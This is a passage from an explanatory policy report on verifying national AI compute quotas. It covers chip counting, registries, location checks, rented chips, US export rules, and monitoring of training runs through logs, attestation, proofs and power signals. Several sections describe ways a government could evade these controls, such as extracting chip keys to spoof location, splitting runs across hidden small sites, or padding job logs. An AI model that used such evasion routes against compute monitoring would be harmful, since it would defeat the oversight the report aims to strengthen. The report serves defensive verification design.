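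Factory records can also list the wrong customer. Processor parts that TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, later turned up in Huawei's products. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cited government officials who believed Huawei had obtained more than two million such parts through shell companies. TSMC presumably knew how many parts it had made, but it did not know who would end up with them.

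Smugglers take chips after a legal sale. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists largely of press reports, court cases and traders' claims. The chips are not especially hard to move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 140,000 chips in complete servers would weigh about 2,300 tonnes, a small part of one large container ship's load.

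Chinese companies have also bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where the sale needed no licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2025. These purchases are not necessarily smuggling, and the seller's records would correctly show a sale to a company in a third country. A verifier would therefore have to investigate who owned the buyer.

### What should a quota count?

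The naval treaties defined a ship's standard displacement so that every government would weigh ships the same way. Governments would need a similar convention for computing capacity, but each available unit leaves something out.

| Unit | What it measures | What a limit in this unit would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Devices that inspectors can count | Large differences in speed between models |
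| TPP | Peak speed, adjusted for the size of the numbers | Memory, connections and running time |
| FLOP/s | Peak or actual speed | Running time, and precision unless the treaty fixes it |
| Total FLOP | All the computation in one job | The capacity to start another job |
| Megawatts | Electricity supplied to a site | Improvements in work done per watt |

American officials use TPP, or total processing performance. They multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

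990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers but gets the same score, so a company can't make the chip look weaker or stronger by quoting its speed at a different precision.

TPP does not measure memory, however. Nvidia's H200 has much the same processing speed as the H100 but larger and faster memory, which makes it better at running finished models. The Vanguard USA nevertheless equates 12 million TPP with about 750 chips of either type. When the United States eased its policy on some chip sales to China in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security required eligible chips to have both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

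A treaty would also have to define which chips count. The AI Diffusion Rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they had enough performance for their area, which made it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. The trade association for American chip makers objected that the rule was too broad because it controlled mainstream products and older chips, whatever their use or the size of the cluster they were in (SIA 2025). A narrower definition would spare more ordinary buyers but give a violator more uncounted chips to combine. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis and say further research is needed to show whether these could be used for a violation.

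For a national quota, the most practical unit is probably the combined TPP of all installed chips above an agreed minimum. Inspectors can count the chips of each model and multiply by its published score. If a country has 30,000 H100s and 10,000 newer chips rated at 40,000 TPP each, its total is

30,000 × 15,800 + 10,000 × 40,000 = 874 million TPP.

Under a limit of 790 million TPP it would be in breach, although under a limit of 50,000 chips it would not.

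A limit on TPP is a limit on speed, and a slower computer can finish the same job if it runs for longer:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would do 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The AI Diffusion Rule required an export licence for models trained with that much computation. A quota on chips can thus slow a training run without preventing it, much as the caps on centrifuges in Iran lengthened the time needed to make material for a bomb. A treaty that forbade the run itself would need to limit the total number of operations, and inspectors would need some way to see how long the chips had run and on what.

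### How could others test a national declaration?

A government's chip accounts should satisfy the same kind of equation as a plutonium plant's:

chips in the country = chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped.

Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so they are easier to count than plutonium powder, which gets stuck in glove boxes and pipes and has to be estimated. In this respect they are more like numbered fuel assemblies. If chip counts disagree, someone has lost a record, made a mistake or lied.

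Production records give the worldwide total of chips. If factories have shipped one million chips and national declarations add up to 950,000, then 50,000 are missing, but the total doesn't show which government has them. Sales records can trace chips to their first buyer, but not to later buyers.

The research group Epoch AI has tried something similar with the information available to it. It traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Finding the buildings was much harder. Epoch AI identified data centres holding only 15 per cent of the chips, or about three million, although it looked only for large ones. Inspectors with access to the companies' own books should do considerably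 better. Even a register that was 99 per cent complete, however, would leave out about 200,000 chips, more than enough for a large data centre.

A compulsory registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and address, and the owner would report every sale or move. Inspectors could then check samples. Say a country has declared 50,000 chips and secretly removed 750 of them. By the formula used for plutonium containers, inspectors who want a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip need to check

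50,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/750)) ≈ 200 chips.

A small sample of chips is enough because a violator needs many, whereas a thief may need only one or two large containers of plutonium. Inspectors would have to check that each sampled chip was genuine and working, since a cheat could put the right label on a broken one.

Broken chips are also a weak point in the accounts. If 5 per cent of the 50,000 fail each year, the owner can honestly remove 2,500 from the register. An owner who reports 8 per cent instead has another 1,500 chips to sell or hide. Operators of plutonium plants can also conceal a theft by overstating their waste, but a failed chip is easier to check than a tank of radioactive liquid. The registry could require owners to hand in their failed chips.

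Location checks could reduce the need for visits. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond its answer takes to arrive. Deliberately delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

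The check depends on a secret key stored in the chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity. Someone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore and take the chip to Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method probably needs better protection against tampering than chips now have. In the meantime, they think governments could immediately introduce physical counts, with cameras to watch for removals. A location check also can't locate a chip that is switched off, which may be in storage, broken or on its way to another country.

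A site's power use provides a rough check on its declared chip count without relying on data from the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or a kilowatt for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment. A site with 50,000 declared H100s should therefore use up to about 50 megawatts. If it uses 70, it may have undeclared chips or inefficient cooling. If it uses 20, the chips may be idle or somewhere else. The check also has to account for the chip model, because a newer chip may do twice the work with the same electricity.

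Satellites can help find undeclared data centres by detecting their cooling equipment, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, they can do so reliably above about 10 megawatts. A government that wanted to hide 50,000 chips could put 5,000 in each of ten buildings. Slow connections between the buildings would once have made this impractical for training, but developers are getting better at dividing a training run among distant sites. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Tracking new chips would not account for those that disappeared before it began.

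### Who counts a rented chip?

A company can rent AI chips in a foreign data centre, send its data and instructions over the internet, and download the finished model. This has no close nuclear parallel, because a country that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still has to move the uranium across a border, where officials can weigh it.

Suppose country A has 50,000 chips at home and its companies rent another 30,000 in country B. A quota based on where chips are located would count 50,000 against A and the rented 30,000 against B, which doesn't use them. A quota based on who uses the chips would count all 80,000 against A. An agreement has to specify which rule applies, or A and B may each truthfully leave the 30,000 out of their declarations.

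Whether to limit chips by location or by user depends on the violation. In a breakout, a government can seize the chips on its own soil, but a foreign host can cut off its access to rented chips within minutes. A limit by location therefore protects better against breakout, for the same reason that diplomats in the 1940s wanted to spread atomic plants among countries. For detecting a secret training run, the user matters more. Inspectors could count every chip in country B without learning that a company from country A was using them, so they would need the data centre's customer records and the names of the people behind its customers.

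For years American export rules mostly controlled where chips were shipped rather than who used them. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the customer. A Chinese company that could not legally import an H100 might therefore rent thousands of them in another country.

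### What does a fixed quota buy after two years?

A kilogram of plutonium is about as useful to a bomb maker today as it was ten years ago, because bomb designs have improved only modestly. The usefulness of a chip changes much faster because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

If algorithms need three times less computation each year, a quota of Q chips can do after t years what would have taken

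Q × 3^t

chips at the start. After two years a fixed quota buys nine times as much, so a country with 50,000 chips can do work that would earlier have required 450,000. To keep the country at its original level, the quota would have to fall to about 5,600. Its companies would have to give up more than 44,000 working chips, and they would certainly object.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei,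 the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the current factor was about four a year. These figures imply that, after two years, the same quota of computation could do between about three and 28 times as much.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned the usual calculation in 2025. They tested many of the main innovations on small models and could account for only a tiny part of the improvement that Ho and his colleagues had estimated. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grew with the amount of computation. If they are right, no single rate of improvement applies to everyone. A government with few chips would gain less from new methods than one with many, so a low quota should stay effective longer than a high one. All of these estimates date from 2025 or earlier, and a treaty would need a committee to keep revising them.

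Better algorithms also make hidden sites smaller. A forbidden training run that needs 100,000 chips today uses about 100 megawatts and is hard to miss. If the number of chips needed fell by a factor of three each year, the same result would take about 11,000 chips after two years and 3,700 after three. By then the site would be well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably recognise a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of computation at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden chips to reach that point before the other parts of verification. Fissile material does not have this problem on the same scale. The IAEA left its significant quantities unchanged between its 2001 and 2022 glossaries.

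### America's limits on other countries' chips

American export controls are the closest real cases to national computing quotas. They limit what other countries may buy or rent, but those countries did not agree to them, and the United States put no ceiling on its own total. Still, they show how officials have turned a limit on computing into numbers and paperwork.

President Biden's administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule would generally have allowed companies from the United States and 18 other favoured places, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, to buy chips without a licence once they had made certain promises.

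 China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under the existing strict controls. Every other country got an allocation.

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's total, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Each approved company in each country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
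| The same, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

A country's allocation did not cap all the computing power it could import. Approved companies had their own allocations, which did not count towards the country's. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to add up the chips for which it had granted licences, so small orders that needed no licence would apparently not have counted either. Thirty separate buyers, each importing 26.9 million TPP through such orders, could have brought in 807 million TPP in one year, more than the country's allocation for three years.

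The allocations for approved companies grew eightfold by 2027. Officials had tried to keep them about 12 months behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. That is a sensible way to preserve a lead, but it would not suit a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, because the limit rises as the leaders advance.

The Bureau would have relied mostly on documents. Exporters had to submit purchase orders with their licence applications, and the Bureau would have used these to publish running totals. Buyers of small orders had to certify that they were within their annual limit. Companies that used chips in manufacturing had to record what entered and left each plant, and update the figures at least every six months. One class of approved company had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data centre and 60 days' before moving them between countries,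 according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Chips that were lost, damaged, broken, moved or resold no longer counted. Officials would have learned from the purchase orders what sellers intended to ship, but much less about where the chips were a year later.

The quota system was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was dropping the rule. SIA had attacked the "country-by-country quota system", and many of the affected governments disliked it too. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes a European Commission spokesperson who said the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that officials were not enforcing the quotas but had not formally removed them from the regulations.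 A new rule formally removed them on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Meanwhile, officials tried other kinds of limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let companies apply to sell chips such as the H200 to China and Macau, but capped shipments of each chip there at half the volume sold in the United States. This cap resembles the 1935 agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. The cap is easy to check from the seller's own books, but it sets no fixed ceiling, because the volume allowed to China rises with American sales.

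A draft American export rule from February 2026 would have set tiers by number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose how they used the clusters and let American officials inspect the site. For 200,000 chips or more in one country, governments would have had to negotiate security assurances. Inspectors could have found false addresses and missing chips that purchase orders would not reveal. But the government withdrew the draft in March, and an American official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage.

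The November 2026 rule covers chips rented to companies from China and other restricted countries, and sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will exceed this threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share resources or workloads. The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to such companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule applies to customers who train or provide models on a restricted company's behalf.

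Much depends on what the supplier knows, so officials have tried to keep suppliers from benefiting from ignorance. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), if a data centre will not say enough about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows a licence is necessary. The 1931 drug convention similarly let a committee set the estimate for any government that failed to send one. The presumption works against a data centre that refuses to answer, but it does less about one that gives a false answer, or about a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators without telling them about one another.

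Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. If algorithms improve threefold each year, then in two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 43 days. A threshold that looks strict in 2026 may therefore be lenient by 2028 unless officials lower it.

The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers there are exempt but have to report every month. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. By comparing the two figures, officials might notice several thousand missing or undeclared chips. They would be unlikely to notice 750 rented ones, which use less than a megawatt and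 draw the same power whoever rents them.

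## Would a compute quota need continuous monitoring of how the chips are used?

An AI agreement could cap the number of chips each country holds, or it could ban certain training runs and let countries keep their chips. Inspectors can check a cap by counting, because chips that arrived in February are usually still there in July. But a training run doesn't change the number of chips, so inspectors enforcing a ban on runs need evidence of how the chips were used between visits.

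### How long does a forbidden run take?

Suppose a country lawfully holds 100,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed. Together they perform

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

a day. If the agreement bans runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the country can complete one in about 29 days. Twelve such runs would fit between one January declaration and the next, and both declarations could truthfully list 100,000 chips.

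If the agreement only capped holdings at 100,000 chips, none of the twelve runs would break it. The government would have to acquire more chips to exceed the cap, and it would probably keep them, since they are expensive and useful. It might bring in extra chips, train a model and remove the chips before the next count, but it would also need a spare building with enough power and cooling. Annual declarations with occasional counts may therefore be enough to verify a cap on holdings, as long as inspectors have some way to find undeclared sites.

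A smaller cap makes each run longer. At the same speed per chip, the times are:

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes so long that inspectors visiting every three months would come at least three times before it finished. But just counting the chips would not reveal the run, and the operator could suspend it during a visit.

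In theory, a cap on chips could be low enough to make a ban on large training runs unnecessary. A country with about 7,900 chips would need a year to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and a country with 79 would need a year for 10^24 FLOP. Few governments would accept such a cap, because it would also stop most ordinary use of AI. An agreement can let countries keep many more chips if inspectors can check how the chips are used.

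The timing condition for fissile material also applies to compute, with the length of the training run replacing conversion time. If analysis takes five days and a response takes 14, inspectors have to examine the evidence less than ten days apart to stop a 29-day run before it finishes. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would depend on approving jobs before they start, because a run of that size can finish in seven hours, which leaves no time for visits.

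Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run too late can't undo it, since the government may already have copied the model. Late detection might still deter the next government from trying if the penalty is heavy and one forbidden model doesn't give a decisive advantage, but nobody knows how large that advantage would be.

### Recording all the time, inspecting now and then

Instruments could continuously record what the chips do, and inspectors could visit at intervals to examine the records, so they would not necessarily have to live at the data centre. If they examined the records every week, a 29-day run could be at most a quarter complete before they saw evidence of it. If they came every three months, the run might have ended two months earlier, but they could still prove that it had happened.

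The operator would first declare every job, with the chips it used and how long it ran. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". It is meant to show that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are too few for a forbidden run.

Over 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million of them, or nearly the whole month's supply. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the remaining 3.6 million are far too few for a complete run. But a government could use that many every month and finish in about 19 months, so inspectors would have to keep a running total of the unexplained hours.

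A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 0.7 million chip-hours, or less than 1 per cent of the operator's chip time for the month. To rule out a run of that size, the operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent of its chip time. Scher and Thiergart warn that it is hard, with most methods of checking, to show that the remaining hours are too few for such a run.

### Testing the list of jobs

A log is useful only if the operator can't rewrite it later. Engineers can protect a log with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes its hash, but the hash doesn't reveal what is in the file. If the operator sends inspectors a hash of each day's log that night, it commits to the log's contents without showing them. The inspectors later choose some days, read those logs and check that their hashes match the ones the operator sent. Sampling at a plutonium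 store relies on the same kind of advance commitment.

A protected log can still be false from the start, so inspectors need a second record to compare with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would copy, hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors asked, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs matched the traffic. This would work only if no data could enter or leave another way. The gateway is still only a schematic design, and it would not show whether a declared job was allowed.

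Inspectors can also repeat part of a job. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training, so inspectors with the code and data could start from one saved version and check that training produces the next. They could check inference by giving the declared model the same question and comparing its answer with the original.

Checking a small sample of entries could be enough. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips divides a month's 72 million chip-hours into 72,000 entries of 1,000 chip-hours each and hides a run of 10^24 FLOP behind 694 false entries. By the sampling formula used for plutonium, a verifier who repeats the work listed in 311 entries has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false one. This would take about 430 chips working all month, less than half a per cent of the operator's total.

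This calculation assumes that repeating the job always exposes a false entry. But different chips may round numbers slightly differently, so an honestly reported job may not give exactly the same result twice. The verifier has to allow some difference, but not enough to hide another job. Amodo Design, a British engineering company, is working on the method, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). A harder problem is where to repeat the jobs, since the verifier needs secret code, data and weights. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both governments trust not to leak them, but call this "a tall order".

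### Evidence from inside the chip

Some chips can use a secret key to sign a statement about the software they are running, a process called attestation. It can rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents the chip's owner cannot read or change. Free Times reports that the start-up Lucid Computing is building software that would confirm whether a chip was running a particular model or training one, and give outsiders only a yes or a no. This would protect trade secrets better than handing over the code.

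Present chips may not resist tampering by a well-resourced government, so Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a separate secure processor to each one, in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But at the start of December 2026, David (in Somerville) (2026) judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. He is a blogger who describes himself as a non-expert, so his judgement is weaker evidence than a laboratory test would be.

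In November 2026 Anthropic and its collaborators demonstrated mathematical evidence that does not depend on a secure chip. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves a particular model generated a reply, without revealing the model's weights. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes per model. It can then attach a proof of about 19 megabytes to a reply, which a customer can check in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

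Producing the proofs takes much more computation. The team measured about 72 times the normal chip time, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. Proving just one reply in 100 would still add about 72 per cent to a provider's total chip time. One reply in 1,000 is a more realistic rate for random checks and would add about 7 per cent.

FlashProve also requires a special version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Researchers compared this version with 192 stored replies that the model had produced in the ordinary way, and none matched the special version's preferred wording all the way through, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A data centre would therefore have to change how it runs its models to use these proofs. A proof about one reply also does not show whether the other chips in the building were training something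 else. Anthropic says only that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for checking limits on the pace of AI development, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

### Evidence from cables and power supplies

Training and inference have different networking needs, and inspectors could use this difference to prevent some violations. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

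A group of chips that produced 100,000 words or parts of words a second, at four bytes each, would send only 3.2 megabits a second. Groups that train one model together have to send far more data, because they exchange adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, a full exchange is 800 gigabytes. That would take more than a week over a connection of 10 megabits a second, and a normal training run involves many thousands of exchanges.

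A single isolated group of chips would need about 62 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 226 days for one of 10^24. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the method would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. But developers are learning to train models with less communication, so a connection that is slow enough today may be too fast in a few years.

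Inspectors could also measure a chip's power use and other physical signals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers, programs that sort computing jobs into types, have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers used power and network measurements, along with data on how busy the processors and memory were. The users in these tests were co-operating, and nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguised their work. Power use alone is a less reliable way to identify training, since a climate simulation can have a similar power pattern.

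A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate can also produce many false alarms. If a data centre runs 10,000 lawful jobs a month and the classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, inspectors have 500 false alarms to investigate. They would do better to use the classifier to choose which jobs to rerun.

Researchers have started to work on disguised training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) deals with signals that hardware unintentionally gives off while running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns the electric current a chip draws, and cites a set of recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips that includes training episodes hidden in declared inference. Detecting these episodes is a more realistic test than classifying honestly declared jobs, although a government would presumably try harder to hide its training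 than the researchers did.

### Where the proposals put the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of where chips are, and only two would cap chip production. Researchers evidently do not treat declarations and inspectors as alternatives, though diplomats in the 1940s often did. The table compares some of the main ideas, including a more recent one that would set no cap.

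| Proposal | Limit | Declarations | Inspectors and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Examples only, including a ban on large runs | Chips and their jobs | Counts, cameras and repeated jobs |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Rules on large-scale AI, with no set figure | Computing use | Six separate layers of checks |
| Draft agreement, November 2025 | No runs above 10^24 FLOP | Chips, and runs above 10^22 FLOP for approval | Ongoing access to monitored sites |
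| Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026 | Any threshold the parties choose | Existing chips, when the agreement begins | Tracking of new chips, monitored sites and searches for hidden ones |
| Daley, August 2026 | No cap on capability | Large runs, before they start | Monitoring of those runs |

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears AI much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Some existing models used more than the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

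Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips could reach the lower threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP. However, 1,000 such groups working together could reach the upper threshold in less than two days, so the rule depends on inspectors noticing if many small groups start to co-operate.

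Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, because the threshold is so low that a large data centre could complete a forbidden run within hours. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices in the chips will later allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections. They also want to restrict research into more powerful AI. Counting chips would not reveal this research, so they rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

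Other drafts would set much higher limits. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* also limits processing speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, at which a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years. *Keep the Future Human* allows 10^20 FLOP per second, which would shorten the run to 116 days. The lower speed limit therefore gives inspectors about ten times as long to notice a forbidden run.

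Baker and colleagues, at the American research institute RAND, rely on several independent methods so that a government would have to defeat all of them. Their six layers are security features in chips, devices that monitor networks, sensors that measure chips from outside, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

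1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88 per cent.

The layers are not fully independent, however, because an undeclared site would lack the chip features, network devices and sensors installed for inspectors. Only the last three layers would remain, and the chance would fall to about 66 per cent.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes that governments warn each other before starting large training runs and accept monitoring of those runs, with no cap on capability. New START similarly required Russia to announce when a missile was about to leave its factory. Declaring runs in advance makes an agreement easier to accept, and a government would have less reason to hide a run if it was legal. But it might still want to surprise its rivals, and they would need much the same evidence to rule out an undeclared run as they would under a ban.

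In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed changing the chips instead. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes their plan to pause production of chips that can train new models, perhaps for ten years, and make "inference-only" chips in their place. Inspectors could then concentrate on chip designs and factories. But millions of chips that can train models already exist, so governments would still have to monitor them or shut them down.

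### Would monitoring expose secrets?

A company's model weights may be its most valuable property, and its data centres may also process customers' private data. Military users have secrets too. Daley notes that the evidence used to reassure a rival may also expose what a country wants to hide, the same conflict that troubled the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could lead to leaks of sensitive information.

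Inspectors can check compliance without seeing everything. At Votkinsk, American inspectors checked missiles without entering the assembly halls. A hash reveals nothing about a file until inspectors ask to see the file, and a yes-or-no answer from a chip reveals very little. Rerunning a job to check it exposes much more. Most of the methods that protect secrets best have not yet been tested against a hostile government.

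Governments might want to exempt military data centres. If the limit on a run were 10^26 FLOP, a small exemption might be tolerable, because an exempt site with 5,000 chips would need more than a year and a half to reach it. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same site could complete a forbidden run in six days.

### Would China trust the instruments?

Chinese officials are sceptical of Western verification technology. Free Times traces this partly to 2025, when American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, and Nvidia was drawn into the dispute. A chip that can report its location to an inspector might also report it to an intelligence agency. The United States could reasonably have similar doubts about attestations from Chinese chips.

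Under Plan A, a proposed American–Chinese agreement, AI chips would eventually carry software that let either government stop them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This would let each side respond quickly to cheating, but it would also let each side shut down much of the other's economy in a crisis.

Instruments outside the chip may be easier to trust, because both governments could help design them and each could take apart some devices from a batch before the rest went into service. Experts from the two countries are at least discussing the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, calls for research on verification that both countries can trust. The researchers divide the methods into those based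 on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and say that all need further work before governments could adopt practical arrangements.

### Hidden sites and divided runs

None of these records covers an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a government could not easily hide 100,000 H100s, but that searchers cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Smaller sites look more ordinary. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

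How much this matters depends on the threshold. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 289 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, during which an employee might talk or an intelligence agency might notice the electricity use. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take it three days. Tracking new chips would limit the search to chips that already existed when the agreement began, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that perhaps a million of these would remain unaccounted for.

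A government could also divide a run among several declared sites. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that small and medium-sized groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might together complete a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Classifiers also become less accurate when training is spread among several providers. Records of traffic between the sites would help, because the parts of a run have to exchange information. But inspectors would need them from every site that could take part.

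### Cost

Continuous inspection by people would require many inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. If each had 30 resident inspectors, as Votkinsk did, an agency would need about 10,000 to 40,000 people. If the sites kept reliable records and a team of five visited each one for a working week every quarter, about 150 to 600 inspectors would be enough, not counting travel and analysis. Many of these data centres have few AI chips and would not need inspection, although some smaller sites might.

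Opponents also object that the necessary rules would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that Plan A would mainly require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, much as American companies already do when they make or sell addictive medicines. The blog's author guesses that this might raise chip prices by a few per cent. He says the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, so a 5 per cent increase would set buyers back by less than two months.

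This reply deals better with registration than with secrecy, because a pharmacy does not have to let a foreign government examine its most valuable product. The estimate also leaves out the cost of starting before the tools are ready. David (in Somerville) thinks an agreement to pause training in 2026 would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

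### What governments have agreed so far

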